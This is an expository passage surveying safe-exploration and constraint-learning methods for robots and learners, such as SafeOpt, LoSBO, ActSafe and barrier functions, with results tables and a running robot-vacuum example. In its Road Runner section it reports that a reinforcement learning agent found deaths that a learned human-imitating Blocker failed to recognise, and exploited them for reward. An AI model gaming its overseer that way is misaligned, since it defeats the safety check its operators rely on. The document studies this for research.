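Some popular variants of SafeOpt drop L and permit any point where the Gaussian process's own lower bound clears the limit. They get stuck too, as Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, show. In the usual models, two points have less to do with each other the farther apart they are. Far from all measurements, the model falls back on its starting assumption, an average margin with a large uncertainty, and the lower bound is then below the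 limit. For a limit of zero and data scaled to unit variance, the model's probability that a new point is safe is at most

Φ( (Nδ/s²) / √(1 − Nδ²/s²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the number of measurements, s² the noise variance, and δ the highest covariance between the new point and any measured one. In the paper's example, N = 10 and s² = 0.01. Beyond a distance of 0.563 from the data, δ is below 0.002 and the probability can't exceed about 97.7%, which is what β = 2 requires. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the learner doesn't enter it. The limit moves outwards as N grows, and by this formula it would stop excluding a point 0.7 away after about 80 measurements. But the formula is a worst case, and the model's actual reach was shorter.

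An expert who knows where the regions are can solve the problem by supplying a safe starting point in each one. Li and colleagues instead use data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier machine of the same series. They fit one Gaussian process to both tasks, which estimates how closely the two margins correspond. If the earlier machine was safe in the second region and the correspondence is close, the lower bound there can exceed the limit before the new machine has been tested near that region. In their illustration, the two margin functions were almost identical. Misleading data from the related task could make the learner confident that an unsafe region is safe, so this method replaces part of the smoothness assumption with an assumption about how similar the tasks are.

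### Measuring only what the decision needs

Even within the reachable set, SafeOpt measures parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, avoids this with GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on for any planner that ignores safety. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set, an inner approximation of the safe set based on lower bounds, and an optimistic set of everything that could still be safe, based on upper bounds. The planner proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If the decision is also in the pessimistic set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise GoOSE measures safe points that could help certify the decision, until it either certifies it or removes it from the optimistic set. If the decision is removed, the planner proposes another. For systems that move, GoOSE also requires a safe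 path to each state and back, which keeps the system out of states it can't safely leave.

The researchers tested GoOSE on simulated Mars terrain, where a rover had to find a path to a goal without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. They compared it with SMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores in all directions, and with SEO, which takes the goal into account but may fail to find an existing path. These are the results for 64 routes, as percentages of SMDP's:

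| Algorithm | Measurements before the first path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

On 800 artificial maps, SMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. SEO's exploration routes required much less driving than GoOSE's, so GoOSE is the better choice when measuring is the harder part and SEO when driving is. How many measurements GoOSE saves also depends on the task. If the planner keeps proposing decisions all along the boundary, GoOSE has to explore the entire reachable set, and the theorem guarantees only that it needs no more measurements than the worst-case bound for full exploration.

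*Transductive active learning* is a more general version of the same idea. The learner wants to know about a set of targets, which may lie outside the set of points it may measure. The method in *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) always takes the measurement that most reduces uncertainty about the targets. In safe optimisation, the targets are all settings that could still be both safe and optimal, so a measurement inside the safe set can be worthwhile for what it reveals about a promising setting outside it.

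The paper divides the uncertainty about a target into a part that shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate and a part that would remain even if the learner knew the margin perfectly at every point it is allowed to measure. The remaining part is large for a distant safe region, so more measurements inside the first region can't replace outside information, such as data from a related task.

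Hübotter and colleagues tested two versions of the method on two artificial problems and on tuning a simulated quadcopter. With the same number of measurements, both versions got at least as close to the best safe setting as the strongest existing methods, and neither broke a constraint. They report the comparison as learning curves, so it doesn't give a single figure for how many fewer measurements the method needs.

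### The number that keeps the machine safe

GoOSE's theorem requires a carefully computed β, the multiplier in the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x). In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 3 because the theoretical value slows exploration. They also did not use a Lipschitz constant, because it is hard to estimate. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used similar shortcuts, often fixing β at 2, 3 or 4.

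As in level set estimation, bounds set 2 standard deviations from the mean give about 95% confidence at each individual point, but SafeOpt needs bounds that hold at all points and after every measurement. The 95% figure also relies on the assumption that the margin function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, whereas a machine has one fixed margin function, which may be unusual.

A valid β for a fixed function is

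β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, R limits the size of the noise, λ is the model's assumed noise variance, and K lists the similarity between each pair of measured points. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness. Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this formula Real-β-SafeOpt.

The tests used 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. Each method was run 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run and δ = 1%. Performance is the function's value at the final setting, scaled so that the safety limit is 0% and the best possible value is 100%.

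| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
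| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 broke the safety limit on average across the 100 functions, but on the worst function 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. An engineer with a single machine can't rely much on the average, because they can't tell beforehand whether the machine's safety margin is one of the difficult functions.

With B = 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the same function broke the limit, although δ allows only 100. The violation rate averaged over all functions was just under 1%, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem. With the correct norm, no runs broke the limit, partly because the learner never left its starting point in 30% of them.

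A wrong smoothness setting can also lead to safety violations. Real-β-SafeOpt violated the limit even with the correct norm when the Gaussian process's lengthscale, the distance over which functions vary, was set four times too long.

Many users report success with a fixed β, which is consistent with the experiments, where most runs with β = 2 were safe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but doesn't guarantee safety. That may be acceptable when a violation only causes a trial to fail, but not when it injures a patient.

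### Why users don't know the norm

The norm belongs to a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the family of functions that fits the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption. Roughly speaking, it grows with a function's size and roughness over its whole domain. For example, a function made up of well-separated bumps, each 3 units high and exactly the shape the model expects, has a norm of 3 with one bump, 6 with four, and 30 with a hundred. The norm therefore also depends on regions that the machine must never enter, where the margin may well be roughest.

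An engineer may know the robot's top speed, its brakes and the friction of the floor, but nobody has a method for turning such knowledge into a limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm. Some describe it as a kind of energy that is high for functions that oscillate rapidly, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Others compute it from the function's exact values at many points, but a learner has only a few noisy measurements. These computations also generally approach the norm from below, while safety requires an upper limit. The limit can't be found safely by trial and error either, because a trial with too small a value can cause harm.

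Choosing a huge B to be safe doesn't work, because β is always at least B. Suppose the estimated clearance near the starting point is 12 cm and the uncertainty is 1 cm. The lower bound is 10 cm with β = 2, 2 cm with β = 10, and −8 cm with β = 20, at which point the learner can't certify the point as safe. If this is true of every new point, the learner can't explore at all. It's also unclear which values of B are huge, since nobody knows what a normal value would be for a given machine.

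### Leaving the norm out

Fiedler and colleagues propose to keep the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) permits a setting x′ if

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0,

where y is a reading taken at x and E is the largest possible measurement error. The true margin at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x′ it can fall by at most L times the distance, so x′ is safe. This holds with certainty if E and L are correct. The table of braking distances above is an example of this rule with E = 2 cm and L = 2.

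The Gaussian process still chooses which permitted setting to measure next, so a poor β can only slow down the search. With β = 2, LoSBO had the best final performance of the methods compared. It is not guaranteed to explore everything it could, and the researchers suspect it fails to do so in some unusual cases, though they saw none. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO checks every point of a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three variables. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches without a grid, and the researchers ran it on problems with up to ten variables.

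The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the zero violations don't show that users can supply a correct L. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and E are usually unknown as well. Estimating L from data doesn't solve this, because the measurements for the estimate would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues (2025) answer that engineers can often derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, and must judge case by case whether they can trust it.

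An engineer can work out without a single trial how quickly the vacuum cleaner's margin shrinks with speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so up to 1 metre per second the margin shrinks by at most 1.7 cm for each additional centimetre per second. But at the edge of the loose rug the margin drops suddenly, and no value of L allows for a jump. With E = 2 cm and L = 2, a reading of 140 cm when braking starts at 170 cm would lead LoSBO to treat every distance down to 101 cm as safe. It would therefore permit braking on the rug, which lies between 120 and 135 cm. Someone still has to check the assumption behind L, although this is easier than checking an assumption about a norm.

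### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses the norm but estimates it during the run. The norm of the current best estimate μ is easy to compute, but it is usually too small, because a few measurements miss much of what the function does. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from this value and from how densely the learner has sampled. PACSBO then generates random functions that fit all measurements so far. It requires the predicted norm to exceed their average norm by a margin that covers the error from using a limited number of random functions. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm over infinitely many such functions.

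In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high value from the sorted list of random norms, and prove safety for the complete algorithm. They now assume that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random norms. They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the measurements. A local norm can be much smaller than the global one because rough behaviour far away doesn't affect it, so the learner can explore faster.

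In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm was too low for two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the safety limit when it assumed a norm of 1, and didn't find the best setting in the available time when it assumed 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also stayed safe in six simulated robot tasks and in 30 trials with a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright.

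These are good results, but the formal guarantee is weaker than they suggest. With the settings in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and even this holds with 99% confidence. The 200 test functions were also random combinations of the same building blocks as the functions that the algorithm generates for comparison, which favours its main assumption. A real machine's margin isn't generated that way. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their random functions amount to a prior belief about the true one. Instead of guessing a number, the user has to trust that the machine resembles the random functions.

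### Exploring with a system that moves

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single choice of settings, which works for a controller with a few parameters. It doesn't scale to a neural network with thousands, because it would have to track a safe set in thousands of dimensions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for controllers this large. The algorithm learns which state follows each action instead of learning the margin directly, and a known cost function defines what is harmful.

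After every episode, ActSafe keeps all models of the motion that are compatible with the data. For each policy, it looks for the compatible model under which the policy would do the most harm. It permits a new policy if that policy is close enough to a permitted one whose worst-case cost is well below the limit. This is the expansion step from the braking example, with policies in place of distances and the gap between worst-case cost and limit in place of the margin. For a set number of episodes, ActSafe runs the permitted policies that lead to the least familiar states, which narrows down the models and enlarges the safe set. It pursues the actual reward only after these episodes, because an algorithm that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to permit a better policy.

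The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The motion and the cost have known Lipschitz constants.
- The random disturbances are independent and normally distributed.
- At least one safe policy is available at the start.
- The functions that describe the motion have a norm below a known limit B.

The last condition brings back the problem that LoSBO avoids, this time for every component of the motion. As and colleagues note that other models can replace the Gaussian process if their uncertainty estimates are reliable, but then someone has to show that they are.

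ActSafe also limits only the expected total cost of an episode, not the harm at each step. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy under which the robot falls down the stairs in one episode out of a hundred meets the limit. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses a version with neural networks, to which the theorem doesn't apply. On standard benchmarks, this version had significantly fewer violations than other methods, but still had some.

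## How many labels can demonstrations and unlabelled data replace?

The learner can also use recorded demonstrations to find safe states without asking or experimenting. The owner may have steered the vacuum cleaner by remote control for weeks, leaving recordings of thousands of states in which nothing went wrong. If the owner drives carefully, these states are safe, and nobody has to label them one by one. They aren't doomed either, because the rest of the recording shows a way to continue without harm.

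A careful owner's demonstrations contain no unsafe examples. If the robot never crosses a loose rug in the recordings, the rug may be dangerous, or it may just not have been on the robot's route.

### What follows from a safe demonstration

Suppose the floor consists of twelve cells and the robot can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move √2. The owner drives from B1 to B4 by way of A2 and A3:

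| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not visited | visited | visited | not visited |
| B | start | not visited | not visited | goal |
| C | not visited | not visited | not visited | not visited |

Each of the eight unvisited cells could be safe or unsafe, so 2⁸ = 256 different unsafe sets fit this recording. If the owner always takes the shortest safe route, at least one of B2 and B3 must be unsafe, because the recorded route has a length of about 3.83 and the straight one through those two cells has a length of 3. That leaves 192 sets. We can't tell from the recording whether B2, B3 or both are unsafe. It gives no information about the other six cells, because no shorter route passes through them.

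Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It needs a model of how the robot moves and the objective the demonstrator was trying to minimise. It randomly generates routes with a lower objective value than the demonstration, then looks for unsafe sets that contain at least one state from each of these routes and no demonstrated state. A route that differs from the demonstration in many places gives little information, so the algorithm also varies short pieces of the demonstration, because if a lower-valued route contains only one new state, that state must be unsafe.

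Their test case was a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe area. At the start, about 34 million unsafe sets were possible.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe states | Sets that also explain why cheaper routes were avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited. The better routes that the demonstrator didn't take prove that six of these cells are unsafe, and that at least one of the other two is too. A learner that asks about one cell at a time and assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe area would need 25 labels, so the demonstrations replaced all but one or two. More demonstrations wouldn't replace the remaining labels, because no better route passes through only one of the two undetermined cells.

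The larger an unsafe area is, the more of it demonstrations leave undetermined. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most Δx per time step, demonstrations can prove only the outermost Δx of an unsafe area to be unsafe. Any route that goes deeper also crosses this outer layer, and a violation there would be enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided the route. For a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at most 6 cm per time step of a tenth of a second, this layer is 6 cm thick. Along a long straight edge, the algorithm may recover less than that.

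Chou and colleagues call a cell unsafe only if every unsafe set that fits the data contains it. This rule, which they describe as conservative, guards against forbidding safe cells, but a robot that entered every cell not yet proved unsafe would make many false-safe errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) also calls a cell safe only if every such set excludes it, and leaves a cell undecided if the sets disagree. Without an assumption about shape, such as the one behind convex-hull methods, only the demonstrated states are guaranteed safe.

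The inference also depends on how good the demonstrator is. In the grid of twelve cells, the owner's route is 28% longer than the straight one. If the owner sometimes drives detours that long for no reason, the recording proves nothing about B2 and B3. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's own route. As the cost rose from 90% to 100%, the probability they assigned to the route being unsafe fell to zero. The learned map had larger errors in this experiment than in any of their others.

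### Positive-unlabelled constraint learning

Grids become impractical with many variables. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit a neural network instead. The name refers to data in which some examples are known to be positive, here meaning safe, and the rest are a mixture without labels. Their method, PUCL, also assumes a known reward. It works in rounds:

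1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current learned constraint.
2. Run this policy from the starting points of the demonstrations, and keep only the runs that earn more than the demonstration did. Each of these presumably breaks the unknown constraint somewhere, but many of its states may be safe, so all of them count as unlabelled.
3. Measure how far each unlabelled state is from the nearest demonstrated states, and treat it as unsafe if the distance exceeds a threshold. From each run, add the state closest to those already picked.
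4. Train the network to separate the demonstrated states from the picked ones, including those picked in earlier rounds.
5. Start the next round with the new constraint.

Step 2 searches for violations, so it should be run in a simulator. Step 4 keeps the earlier picks because the policy stops producing states in areas it has learned to avoid, and without those picks the network can go back to classifying those areas as safe.

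Suppose the owner steers around the rug and the policy drives straight across it. Five of the policy's states are 3, 8, 14, 9 and 4 cm from the owner's track, and the middle three are on the rug. With a threshold of 12 cm, step 3 picks the state at 14 cm and adds one neighbour, so it misses one of the states on the rug. With a threshold of 2 cm, it picks all five, including two on bare floor. Choosing the threshold means deciding how far safety extends beyond the demonstrations, which the learner was supposed to find out. Peng and Billard call the dependence on this threshold the method's main limitation.

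*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), by the same researchers, describes another method, which needs no distances. It assumes that the policy and the demonstrator visit the safe states in similar proportions. A network trained to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states then gives every safe state about the same score. The cut-off between safe and unsafe is half that score, so a score of 0.4 gives a cut-off of 0.2. But if the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the right and the policy passes it on the left, the left side looks unsafe even if it isn't. The PUCL paper calls the assumption potentially unrealistic and drops it.

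In one test of PUCL, a simulated robot arm had to infer from 30 demonstrations that its user wanted it to move more slowly than its motors allowed. With PUCL, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 87% of the area covered by either region, compared with 77% for an earlier method, MECL. PUCL's policy moved too fast in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for MECL's.

In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders after ten demonstrations. Peng and Billard compared two ways of producing the policy:

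| | Reinforcement learning | Rotating the planned motion away from forbidden regions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe points that the constraint forbids | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Forbidden points that are in fact unsafe | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps in which the policy is unsafe | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The constraint forbids a region about 2 to 2.4 times as large as the one that is actually unsafe, and more than half of what it forbids is safe. This hardly matters for a robot arm that only has to reach a target, but a robot vacuum cleaner would leave a lot of safe floor uncleaned.

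The low violation rates therefore don't show that the boundary is accurate, and neither does a higher reward. In the paper on memory replay, Peng and Billard reran a published comparison in which MECL had seemed to learn a better constraint than a plain classifier, because its policy earned more reward. The two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one, and the difference in reward came from a penalty setting used to train the policy.

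### Labelling the moments before a crash

Recordings of failed runs contain unsafe examples, but only the collision has an obvious label. In some of the states just before it, the driver could still have stopped, but in others the collision was already unavoidable.

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) let the program label these states. A *control barrier function* B is positive on a set of states that the system can always stay within and negative in the failure set. In every state of the first set, some action must keep B from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. B therefore accounts for what can still happen, like V in the vacuum cleaner example, although the set where B is positive may leave out some viable states.

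In the simulations, every state from a run without a collision counted as safe and every collision state as unsafe. The last nine steps (1.8 seconds) before a collision had no label. Three neural networks learn together. One represents B, one proposes the safest action in each state, and one judges whether a state resembles the training data. The program labels a state safe if the proposed action leads to a state that resembles the training data and has a positive value of B. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe.

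The vacuum cleaner at full speed, 35 cm from the stairs, can brake and stay within familiar, safe states, so it gets the label "safe". At 25 cm, no action can keep it within those states, so it gets the label "unsafe". Both labels are correct, and no person had to work out the braking distance.

The weak point is that B supplies labels for its own training, and its values in unfamiliar states are guesses. The program therefore also checks whether a state is familiar. When Yu and colleagues removed this check on the simplest simulated vehicle, whose controller sets its acceleration directly, B quickly overfitted the labelled states. Its values were then a poor basis for labelling the rest, and learning slowed noticeably.

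Yu and colleagues also varied the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data for a simulated vehicle that steers like a bicycle. With 5,000 labelled states, adding even a small number of unlabelled ones made learning much faster. With plenty of unlabelled states, more labels helped only up to a point. They explain that the states known to be safe often come from cautious driving, far from the limit, while the unlabelled ones come from riskier driving close to it. This fits the example of five labels on a line, where three added nothing. The experiment doesn't show how many unlabelled states can replace a labelled one, and a different vehicle might need a different mix.

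For a test with a real robot among pedestrians, someone drove the robot by hand for 40 minutes, about 25 of them in runs that ended in failure. The learned barrier then brought the robot safely to its goal in 28 of 30 runs. Standard barrier learning, which labels a fixed stretch before each collision as unsafe, succeeded in 14, and three navigation programs that don't learn a barrier succeeded in 24, 24 and 26. The improvement over standard barrier learning is large, but the two-run lead over the best navigation program could easily be chance. Both of the new method's failures happened because a pedestrian moved in a way that the training data didn't cover.

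### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can also choose which demonstration to request. Suppose the learner in the twelve-cell grid knows that C2 is safe and asks the owner to drive from A2 to C2. The route through B2 is 2 units long, and a detour through B1 or B3 is 2.83. If the owner drives straight, B2 is safe and B3 is the unsafe cell. If the owner takes a detour, B2 is unsafe. Either way, the learner finds out whether B2 is safe, whereas it might learn nothing about B2 from a drive along row C.

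*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) learns the boundary of a safe set in continuous spaces from demonstrated shortest paths. If a path bends and nothing else explains the bend, it must be touching the boundary there. Each such point gives the boundary's position and direction, which is far more information than a yes-or-no label. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to these points and samples several plausible boundaries from it. On each sampled boundary, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal for a new demonstration whose shortest safe path would probably touch the boundary at that point.

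Qiu and colleagues compared this with random starts and goals. The table gives the share of test points that each learned constraint misclassified.

| Simulated robot and obstacle | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 0.81% | 5.77% |
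| Accelerating point in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |
| Accelerating point in a plane, rectangle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

Choosing the demonstrations reduced the errors in every case, usually by a factor of three or more, but only slightly for the rectangle. With random demonstrations, the remaining errors were mostly near the boundary, where they matter most. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a robot arm with seven joints, but they give no accuracy figure because it is hard to sample test points in seven dimensions.

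An optimisation program produced the simulated demonstrations, so they followed the boundary exactly. People usually keep some distance from it. If the owner always stays 10 cm away from the rug, the learner will place the boundary about 10 cm too far out, which is a false-unsafe error. The algorithm also accepts a start or goal that it estimates is only 55% likely to be safe, or 30% for some starts. A person would have to refuse some of these tasks, but each refusal would be a useful label.

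### Barriers without safety labels

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use no safety labels, only recordings of an expert's positions. They build on *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a network learns to tell the expert's states from the learner's, while the learner tries to behave indistinguishably from the expert. They require this network to have the form of a barrier function, positive on the expert's states and negative on the learner's. They added this requirement to three existing imitation methods and tested each in a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training. They then tested two of the methods on a small real car, with 20 trials for each version.

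| Method | Simulated collisions, without and with barrier | Real collisions, without and with barrier | Real trials that reached the goal, without and with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5%, 0% | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |
| MPAIL | 12.3%, 0% | 6, 0 | 0, 13 |
| AIRL | 0%, 0% | not tested | not tested |

The barrier made GAIL and MPAIL safer. AIRL had no collisions in the maze even without it, so the barrier isn't the only way to avoid them. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. With GAIL, the car avoided every obstacle but reached its goal only once.

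The car did have some information about safety. The barrier network received the car's position and a map value showing whether an obstacle occupied that spot, and in the real trials a motion-capture system supplied the true obstacle positions. A network can learn that the expert is never on an occupied spot and so treat a new wall as unsafe, but it couldn't do this for a loose rug that the map doesn't show.

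The method also treats everything the learner does during training as unsafe. This is reasonable early in training, when the learner behaves badly, but less so as the learner improves. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that if the expert shows only a few of the valid ways to do a task, the barrier may suppress the others.

### When unlabelled data show where the boundary runs

*Semi-supervised learning* uses labelled and unlabelled data together. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) surveys the theory. Most methods assume that the distribution of the cases is related to their labels. Under the *cluster assumption*, cases in the same dense group tend to share a label. A closely related assumption is that the boundary runs through a region where cases are rare. In *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*,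 the benefit of unlabelled data also depends on an assumption of this kind. If it holds, the error can fall exponentially with the number of labels, since a few labels are enough to identify each group's label.

Without such an assumption, unlabelled data save few labels. If labels are noise-free and the learner gets them for random cases, even knowing the distribution of cases exactly reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor on the order of d · log(1/ε), where d is again the VC dimension. This bound assumes that the learner without that knowledge may make twice the error. Even this saving disappears if every possible labelling of a finite set of cases is allowed. These limits don't apply to a learner that uses a pool of unlabelled cases to choose its queries, as in bisection.

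According to the survey, if the features of a case cause its label, the distribution of the features gives no information about how the label depends on them. Safety is usually like this, because the robot's speed and distance cause the fall. A record of which speeds and distances occur therefore doesn't show which of them are safe. The record becomes informative if someone who knew the limit chose the states, as in a careful demonstration. A model of the robot's motion can also make it informative by connecting unlabelled states to labelled ones, as in the method of Yu and colleagues.

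Suppose several people in a household are recorded driving the robot towards the stairs at full speed, and they start to brake either 5 to 15 cm or 50 to 90 cm from the edge. One label from each group is enough to classify every recorded case correctly. The limit of 30 cm lies in the gap between the groups, and two labels aren't enough to locate it, but few cases fall in that gap.

In another household, drivers brake late to clean as much floor as possible, and the distances form a single group from 20 to 45 cm. The learner gets one label, "safe" at 40 cm, and extends it to the whole group. It then permits braking at 22 cm, and the robot falls. This situation isn't unusual, since cleaning more floor is a reason to go right up to the limit, and some drivers will misjudge it. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data would have had no basis for extending the label that far.

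Mey and Loog stress that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the assumption behind the method is false. They also describe a proof that, for a common type of classifier, every semi-supervised method does worse than the same classifier trained on the labels alone for some labelling of the unlabelled cases. In the second household, a single query at 25 cm would have exposed the mistake.

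## What have labelling trials found in practice?

Researchers have tested labelling on video games, simulated robots and online advertising. The trials used between ten and nearly eight million labels, and in many of them a program with access to the right answers supplied the labels instead of a person.

### Blocking an agent by hand

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early trial in which a person watched an agent learn three Atari games. At each step, the person saw the screen and the action the agent was about to take. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored every screen and action with a label recording whether the person had intervened.

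After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. It then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker scores each action and stops those above a cutoff. A low cutoff also stops many harmless actions. The researchers started with a low cutoff and raised it only until the agent could learn the game, accepting false-unsafe errors to avoid false-safe ones.

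| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | one death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

The results in the first two games are impressive, because without supervision the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. But the trial was easier than it might look, since two of the researchers did the labelling and the games ran slowly while they watched. They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, so nobody had to recognise a state where catastrophe was already unavoidable, such as the vacuum cleaner at full speed 20 cm from the stairs.

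In all three games, an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was never blocked kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer experiences the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it has learned. Even with the Blocker, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one episode out of 80. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently.

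The Pong Blocker also worked for agents other than the one whose behaviour was labelled, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A learned constraint can therefore transfer between agents, at least when the rule is as simple as "stay away from the bottom".

### The death that the classifier missed

In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. An agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the unfamiliar second one. The agent therefore had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise.

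With the first version of the Blocker, the death rate stayed low for 16 million frames and then rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed because this position looks different from other positions.

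The researchers then went through the 20,000 frames of training data and corrected wrong labels. This took 20 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours to collect the labels. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 20. The uncorrected labels had reduced it by a factor of 2.5 compared with no supervision. This is one retraining in one game, so it's not a reliable estimate of how much checking labels helps in general.

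### The cost of waiting for a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time per frame, ρ the number of frames for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The person looked at nearly 20,000 frames, of which only 120 showed a catastrophe in the making.

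The time is this short only because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 111 days without a break. Labelling can therefore take longer with an agent that learns faster, because it stops producing unsafe examples sooner.

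The researchers also consider a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent explores many rooms and can fall off ledges. They assume that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and conclude that watching it would take at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years around the clock. Even at 0.1 seconds, which they regard as the limit of human speed, it would take 116 days around the clock, or nearly 350 eight-hour working days.

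These estimates apply to a person who watches everything in the order it happens. Most of what that person labels is safe, as with the unsafe pockets, where a learner that queries at random uses most of its labels on safe points. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the agent could deliberately look for catastrophes, or that the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory. They add that a program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Such a program would need the reliability that the labels were supposed to provide.

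### Labelling imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for unsafe states deliberately, but in a learned model of the environment instead of the environment itself. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record a wide variety of behaviour and train a world model on it, here called a *dynamics model*.
2. Use this model to compose short imagined trajectories, or sequences of states and actions.
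3. Have the user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks to predict these labels, and return to step 2.
5. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, let the agent plan its actions using the dynamics model and the predicted rewards.

In step 2, the program searches for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

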